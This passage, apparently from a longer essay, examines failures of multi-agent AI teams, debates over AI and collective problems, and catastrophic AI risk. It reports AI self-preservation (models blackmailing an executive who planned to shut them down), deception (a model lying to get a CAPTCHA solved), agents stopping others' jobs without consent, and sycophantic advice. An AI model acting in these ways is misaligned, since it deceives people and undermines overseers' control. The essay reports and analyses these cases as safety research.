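In newer experiments, agents do ordinary office work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios, comparing a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had an agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did in three of the four settings when the team's agents could message each other.

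| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

Some agents interfered with others, but many did nothing at all. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole fall.

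In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent had not received it by the time it ordered. When a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73 per cent of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when those runs were repeated without the rule.

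In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a shared goal and no rival users. The agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis.

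The two goals conflict. Catching 95 per cent of sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. Staying within $1,000 allows treatment for only 14, half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight coders wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In the transcripts, team members kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would miss sick patients. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap across the models.

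People are often less likely to act when they think others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

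The remedy for the AI teams was also familiar from human organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This worked much more reliably than having the agents review one another's work. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in most models. All the models came from one company, so other companies' models may behave differently.

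### What the agents' failures reveal about causes

These experiments show that a group can waste a shared resource or neglect a shared duty even if its members have no bodies, so hunger, fear and pride are not necessary for such failures. Language models learn from human writing and may be copying habits that people acquired by having bodies. But the pieces in Schelling's model followed simple rules, not habits learned from human writing, and they still separated into groups on the board.

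Better evidence comes from a traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), in which drivers choose each day between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Some drivers were simulations that followed a simple learning formula and had never processed any text. When these drivers received the previous day's travel times, they crowded onto one road and then the other.

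The same experiment shows how AI and human failures can differ. Fifty agents running on a small GPT model averaged 64 minutes per trip when a daily message identified the road that had been less crowded. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and switch, about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

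The agents were too much alike, and each avoided the empty road because it expected the others to fill it. Greed cannot explain this, since a selfish driver would have switched. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The effect was weaker in Claude and Gemini models, and in the GPT model when it reasoned before choosing.

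Newer models have a related weakness. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had a job to finish and one round left. One server could take six jobs and another could take two. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it, so they finished six jobs instead of the possible eight. All five models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5, left some capacity unused. Two of the models spread the jobs better when each agent had a different number, even without instructions on how to use it.

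An investigator who assumed that human drivers fail the way these agents do would have been wrong about the warning. The experiments show which causes are enough to produce a failure, but not which ones caused a failure in a particular city or fishery. Fishers might take too much because they expect others to, because they owe money, or because an official sold too many licences. Finding out which requires evidence from the fishery.

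Producing a failure also does not require understanding it. Every driver in a traffic jam helps to cause it, but most could not say why it formed. The GovSim agents emptied the lake largely because they had not worked out what their catches would do. As with the clinic and its new bus, being able to predict what a change would do is a better sign of understanding than having taken part. Living through a failure does not guarantee that ability, and a machine that has never taken part in one might have it.

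### Whether the missing thing is will

Suppose a superintelligence did pass it. Fukuyama grants that it might understand every obstacle to the water system, but holds that "it will have no way of overcoming them". These obstacles resemble the human constraints on Amodei's list of limits to what intelligence can achieve. In this view, superior understanding makes little difference, whether or not it requires living a human life, because the city did not lack understanding.

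Writers on climate change make the same argument. Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, imagines that people spend $15 trillion on a superintelligence and ask it for a plan. It tells them to invest more than $6 trillion a year in cutting emissions, as their own researchers already had. Friedman calls climate change a "willpower problem". Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. Dotson accepts that AI can improve weather forecasts and help find new materials, but says changing policy takes coalitions and public support.

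*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2025), responds to some large promises about AI. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2024 listed "fixing the climate" among the things AI would achieve. It also cites a report that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, favoured building AI data centres at full speed because the world would miss its climate goals anyway.

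The chapter replies that problems such as climate change are hard because many parties, each used to pursuing its own short-term interest, would have to act differently. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may not be one. The chapter accepts that a superintelligence might find a cheap and easy solution, but objects to making the climate worse now in the hope that it will.

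Groups of AI agents can also know a remedy and fail to adopt it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents in a version of GovSim write laws, test them and vote on them. In the harshest condition, five agents needed 35 units of fish a round, but the lake could supply only 28 in the long run, enough for four of them. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member, but when the preview showed who would be expelled, they passed only 1.6 per cent of these laws. Only 1 run in 40 ended without any agent having starved.

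The agents knew about the remedy when they voted against it, and one may well think they were right to reject it. But the way a choice was presented also affected their votes. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the same law would take effect later and the preview showed nobody leaving. The difference remained when they could read the whole law. If human voters are at all similar, an apparently fixed lack of will may depend partly on how the proposal is written.

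"Lack of will" can also describe a failure without explaining it. All ten herders might gladly give up the extra cow if the others did the same, but an observer would see ten extra cows and conclude that nobody cared about the pasture. A survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which Peter Andre and colleagues published in 2024, suggests that something similar happens with climate change. It found that 69 per cent said they were willing to give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, but people guessed on average that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. True willingness may be lower, since respondents didn't have to pay. Still, part of what looks like a lack of will comes from not knowing what other people would do.

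### How technology and rules change what is possible

The best reply to Friedman and Dotson is that the amount of will a remedy requires can change. In the herders' example, herders add a cow only if it is worth over 0.15 more to them than the next best use of their time, because each bears a 0.15 share of the damage. Suppose a new crop lets a herder earn 0.9 from the same effort. The cow's advantage falls from 1 to 0.1, so adding it now means a loss of 0.05. The overgrazing stops without anyone becoming less selfish or having to enforce a rule.

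Dotson's own evidence supports this reply. The falling cost of solar panels and wind turbines has made renewable energy one of the fastest-growing sources of power. Texas, whose leaders have mostly opposed climate policy, generates more wind power than any other American state. If AI made clean steel or cement cheaper than the dirty kind, it would weaken opposition in those industries too, even if people still disagreed about climate change.

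Dotson also mentions the international effort that is healing the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded partly because of how it was designed: it restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as other countries joined, and a fund added later helped poorer countries with the cost. Companies were also developing substitutes. Every country eventually joined. The ozone problem was much easier to solve than climate change, because only a few companies made the chemicals and most people never noticed the substitutes. But it shows that a well-designed agreement can get countries to cooperate when appeals to goodwill would not.

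Something similar happened with Rehm's agents. When the researchers gave the group a treasury of 100 units, more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for all 12 rounds, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five members remained. The agents almost stopped proposing expulsions because they had a way to avoid them. Most groups still failed, since the treasury could help only if they passed a law to share it out. Self-government also seemed to help when fish were plentiful. The share of communities that stayed intact rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

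Cheaper technology is a limited remedy because it does not close coal plants that are already paid for, and it can encourage people to use more energy. The writer Nate Hagens expects AI to extend ecological damage as long as people use it for the same economic goals as before. AI also runs in data centres, and Dotson cites a high estimate that these could use nearly 13 per cent of American electricity by 2028. Delay also adds to the damage, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. Dotson compares two simplified paths to zero American emissions, and total emissions are more than four times as high on the path that involves waiting for a breakthrough.

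Fukuyama's city is a harder case for the reply, because no invention removes an armed water seller. But some cities have overcome such obstacles. In 1993 the water authority of Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, earned nothing from about 72 per cent of its water, because of leaks, illegal connections and customers who did not pay. By 2008 the figure was about 6 per cent, and nearly the whole city had running water. The authority's director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, tied staff pay to results and offered poor households cheaper connections. Foreign donors paid for much of the work, and the prime minister backed higher prices.

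A machine could have proposed all of these measures, and perhaps found better ones. It could also have worked out which opponents would accept compensation and how much to offer them. A machine could therefore do more than Fukuyama's argument allows, because a plan that gives the unions and shopkeepers a reason to agree removes some of the obstacles he lists. Other obstacles could be overcome only with authority. By his own account, Ek Sonn Chan went to the house of an army general who refused to pay for water, and the general put a gun to his head. Ek Sonn Chan came back with armed police and cut off the general's supply.

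## What a gap in understanding would mean for catastrophic risk

A gap in an AI's understanding of people could protect us. An AI that set out to take control of a country might lose if it understood people badly, because it would face many powerful opponents. Collecting one army general's water bill, for example, took armed police as well as a good plan. Other writers think the gap makes AI more dangerous, that it hardly matters, or that the danger lies in people failing to notice it. They are all concerned with catastrophes, meaning events that do very large and lasting damage. Human extinction is the extreme case, and writers call the chance of it existential risk.

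### When a missing skill protects people

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith tell readers who fear an immortal AI dictator to "relax". They argue that to take over, a machine would have to design smarter successors and, at least at first, persuade people to work towards a series of very complex goals. They think that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could do this, and that nobody can build one because nobody can model the brain mathematically.

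*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book, objects that this shows at most that such a machine is beyond present mathematics, and that an imperfect model of the mind might be good enough. The step about persuasion is also weak, because chatbots have already changed voters' minds without matching people in every field. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, recalls an early test in which a model asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had poor eyesight. The test shows that a machine can get human help without understanding people deeply, though one small lie is far from a takeover.

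A system could also do great harm while remaining worse than people in many fields. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the reply to Kelly, accepts that people may always be better at human-style thinking, but argues that an AI could overpower them with a fairly short list of other superhuman skills. An attack on a power grid, for example, might take great skill with software but no tact. The essay also argues that more specialised AIs probably wouldn't protect people, who would have to know in advance which ones they needed.

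The essay is less convincing about the physical world. It concedes that obtaining and refining materials is slow, then assumes that the AI gets what it needs through "some unspecified general villainy". It does not explain how the AI would get past the clumsy robots or suspicious officials that some readers expect to stop it.

A gap in an AI's understanding protects people only if every route to harm requires the understanding it lacks. Suppose a plan has six steps, each needing a different skill, and fails if any step fails. An AI has a 99 per cent chance of success at each of five steps, but only a 1 per cent chance at the sixth, which is to win over a wary official. If the steps are independent, the plan has just under a 1 per cent chance of working. Raising the sixth chance alone to 50 per cent raises the plan's chance to about 48 per cent. If the AI can use a stolen password instead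 of winning over the official, its poor understanding of officials no longer offers any protection.

### Safe because it would not, or because it could not

The evaluation group METR has assessed how much of AI's present safety comes from such limits. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models' goals, and judged that the company's report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and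 relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

Making a model more capable need not make it more dangerous if it is safe because it would not do harm. But if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, the breadth of its abilities matters, since each field in which it catches up with experts may remove some of that protection. A rising average test score would be a poor warning of this, because the last missing skill might be in a field that few tests cover.

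The limits METR has found have little to do with lacking a body. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Epoch AI found the same weaknesses when it tried to automate its own jobs, and AI companies are working hard to remove them.

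This protection may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An AI that improves other AIs could help close the remaining gaps in their abilities, including any in their understanding of people.

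### Machines with something to lose

Kadambi and her colleagues think that the lack of a body makes AI more dangerous. People feel it when they are tired, unsure or under threat, and often become more careful. Marco Iacoboni, a neuroscientist and senior member of the team, told UCLA Health that without internal costs, an AI "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". The team proposes internal embodiment, which would give AI states of its own to monitor and regulate. These states need not copy biology and could be lasting signals that track uncertainty, confidence and how hard the system is working. *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the team expects such a system to hold back an answer or look for more information when it is unsure.

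The proposal is meant to make AI both more careful about its own mistakes and more caring about other people. Making it more careful may not require anything like a feeling. Suppose a system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets 0 for saying "I don't know". If its chance of being right is *p*, answering gains it on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that language models make confident errors partly because most tests use the first rule, and they proposed rules of the second kind. A system trained this way would still need a good estimate of *p*, but it would not have to dread being wrong.

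Making a machine care about people is harder. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots out of soft, easily damaged materials, so that each robot would have its own condition to protect. They suggested two provisional rules for such a robot, to feel good and to feel empathy. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, with Man, Damasio, Iacoboni and others, argued that an AI which recognises feelings without sharing them would tend towards sociopathic behaviour. They concluded that a safe AI must be vulnerable and share in others' distress.

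A robot that followed only the first of Man and Damasio's rules would look after itself. Kadambi and colleagues propose a test in which a model has to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicts with its assigned task. Passing would show that the model can regulate itself, but also that it puts its own condition ahead of its instructions, which is what people who worry about losing control of AI most want to avoid.

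The same paper cites an experiment that bears on whether vulnerability leads to care. Naoto Yoshida and Man trained simple simulated agents that had to maintain their own energy. In one version, an agent could observe how hungry its partner was. In another, the partner's hunger also lowered the agent's own well-being. Agents learned to help only in the second version, so having their own needs and knowing about a partner's needs were not enough.

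Suppose, for example, that giving away some food lowers an agent's well-being by 1 unit and raises its hungry partner's by 3. If the agent gives its partner's well-being a weight of *w*, helping changes its weighted total by 3*w* − 1, so it helps only if *w* is greater than a third. Being able to go hungry does not raise *w* above zero, so the designer has to do that and decide whose hunger counts and how much.

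Even people who share another's distress may leave instead of helping. In a 1981 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Among those who believed they had little in common with her, 64 per cent offered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 per cent if they could leave. Most of those who believed she was like them offered either way. A machine that suffered when people suffered might similarly stop looking, or make people appear content, if that were easier than helping them.

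Nobody has yet given a large language model internal states like those of living things, so the safety argument is still a hypothesis. The experiment with simple agents suggests that the protection comes from the link to other people. Developers may be able to build that link into a machine's goals without giving the machine a vulnerable body.

### Whether feeling gives people a claim to lead

Stewart makes a broader claim for the body in a 2025 article. He accepts that AI may become more capable than people "on almost every measure", and even conscious, but thinks people should still lead because they have a central nervous system through which they feel pain, fear and love. He argues that we know murder is wrong because we can feel something of what it does to the victim. In his view, an AI could learn our ethics but would have no stake in them, and might abandon them as soon as a calculation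 favoured something else. He compares it to a psychopath, who can imitate empathy well enough to win a victim's trust.

The comparison also counts against him, because psychopaths show that having a body is not enough to make someone care. They have nervous systems, and they get hungry and feel pain, though perhaps less than others do. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands being stroked or hurt. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's did, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to empathise. They apparently had much of the ability to empathise but did not use it unprompted.

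Feeling pain may not be necessary either. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been born unable to feel it. They judged how much pain a face showed about as well as other people did. When they could not see the injured person's reaction, they tended to underestimate the pain, especially if they scored low on a test of emotional empathy. So first-hand experience helped when the reaction was hidden, but people who had never felt pain could still recognise it and be moved by it. They had felt other things, though, such as fear and grief, which a machine may never have felt.

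A better argument for human leadership is that people have a right to decide their own future because they will have to live in it. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows far more about it, because it is the patient's body. A machine would not gain the right to decide people's future by surpassing every philosopher at ethics. But a right to lead does not stop anyone from taking power, so this argument is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

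### Knowing what people want and not doing it

A psychopath can know what hurts people without caring, and many researchers think the same could be true of an AI. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human love and grief better than any novelist, and use that understanding to get more steel for paperclips.

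Rob Bensinger applied this idea in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Replying to critics who had said that a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions, he argued that understanding what its makers meant would not give it a reason to do it. The makers would have to build in that reason beforehand, while the system was still too simple to understand them fully. By the time it did, it might resist any change to its goals.

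Bensinger was writing when people expected programmers to specify an AI's goals by hand. Language models instead learn from human writing and approval, and they usually both understand what a user means and do it. This is evidence that understanding and motivation can develop together, but it comes mostly from everyday requests. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and those models are now old. Still, ignorance of ethics or of what embarrasses people does not explain the blackmail.

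If this view is right, a gap in understanding could raise or lower risk, depending on the system's goals. Understanding people makes a system better at helping them, but it also makes a system with harmful goals more effective, because it can more easily work out whom to flatter and what to hide.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for existential risk contains a mistake. They set it out as follows:

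1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they could not control it.
2. As the orthogonality thesis holds, an AI's intelligence does not limit which goals it can have.
3. So a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

In their view, the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about whether their goals are good. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

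Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program, vastly better than any today. People who warn of existential risk suppose that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These thoughts require it to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that can do that could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

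Müller and Cannon object that if AI exceeded experts in every field, it would exceed them in ethics too, so they would expect it to reconsider a goal like making paperclips. On their view, the dangerous system would be one with a gap in understanding, which made it excellent at achieving its goals but unable to question them. They accept that such a system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they do not think it would be a superintelligence.

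Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider any thought that a person can. It could even agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but that would not give it a reason to stop, because its goal is to win at Go.

Häggström also explains why such a system would rarely change its final goal. Suppose the paperclip maker considers protecting ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. It might switch under threat, for example if a stronger AI promised to build a mountain of paperclips in return, but even then it would be doing so for the paperclips.

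Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of this kind. People mostly don't have one, and they sometimes change their deepest aims after reflection. A superintelligence might do the same if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. If each claim independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. The risk would then be lower than the usual argument implies, but still substantial. Even a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings if objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, because other beings might produce pleasure more efficiently.

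Häggström makes the stronger argument in the exchange over whether an intelligent system could have terrible goals, but that doesn't settle how likely such goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that such minds are possible and then arguing as if they had shown them to be likely. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish which goals today's training methods tend to produce, and only evidence about actual systems can settle that.

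### Trusting a fluent adviser

An AI system without hostile goals can still cause a disaster if people rely on it for decisions it makes badly. In a 2016 passage that Landgrebe and Smith quote, Vallor warned about software that isn't "smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on complex human institutions". A system's fluency makes such weaknesses hard to see. Kadambi told UCLA Health that AI systems can sound as though they speak from experience, which worries her when people use them for important decisions.

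People may also want to hand such decisions over. Stewart describes a "lure of surrender", the feeling that it would be a relief to let something cleverer take responsibility because life is hard and people have run the world badly. The reply to Kelly predicts that people will give a helpful AI the data and powers it asks for until they have in effect lost control, perhaps without realising it.

Recent studies show that people trust AI with moral and social questions. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more trustworthy and more correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. Those ratings may have been deserved, but Myra Cheng and colleagues showed in the same year that people also trust advice that harms them. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did,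 even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated this advice as better and trusted the model more.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand were serious cases, in which the AI risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. These cases were more common in conversations about relationships. Some users had Claude write entire messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them word for word. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so the company would not have learned of the problem from their ratings.

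These harms are personal and mostly small, but trust could contribute to a catastrophe if many institutions relied on the same system. Suppose 100 districts each have to decide whether to evacuate before a storm. Local officials are wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. About ten districts get it wrong in each storm, and almost never more than 25. Then an AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time replaces all the officials. The average number of mistaken districts falls to two. But if the AI makes the same mistake everywhere, all 100 districts get it wrong in one storm out of 50.

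Real officials are not fully independent, since they watch the same forecasts, and a real AI would not always give every district the same advice. But the example shows how a system could be better than the experts it replaces and still make the worst outcome more likely. Mistakes about how people behave would be especially likely to recur across districts. An AI that did not realise that farmers will refuse to leave their animals would make that mistake in every farming district.

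People often learn from mistakes and withdraw their trust. They are already wary of AI in some roles; for example, they value a sympathetic message less after learning that a machine wrote it. But learning takes time, and it requires someone who can still do the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had grown used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Also in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower version of the problem that could affect whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI takes over those roles, people may lose the means to correct a mistake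 even after they notice it.

Making some decisions without the AI would limit the damage when it is wrong, but would lead to more mistakes on average. If officials in 30 of the 100 districts decided without seeing the AI's advice, the average number of mistaken districts would rise from 2 to 4.4. In the storm that the AI misjudged, officials in about 27 of those districts would still decide correctly.
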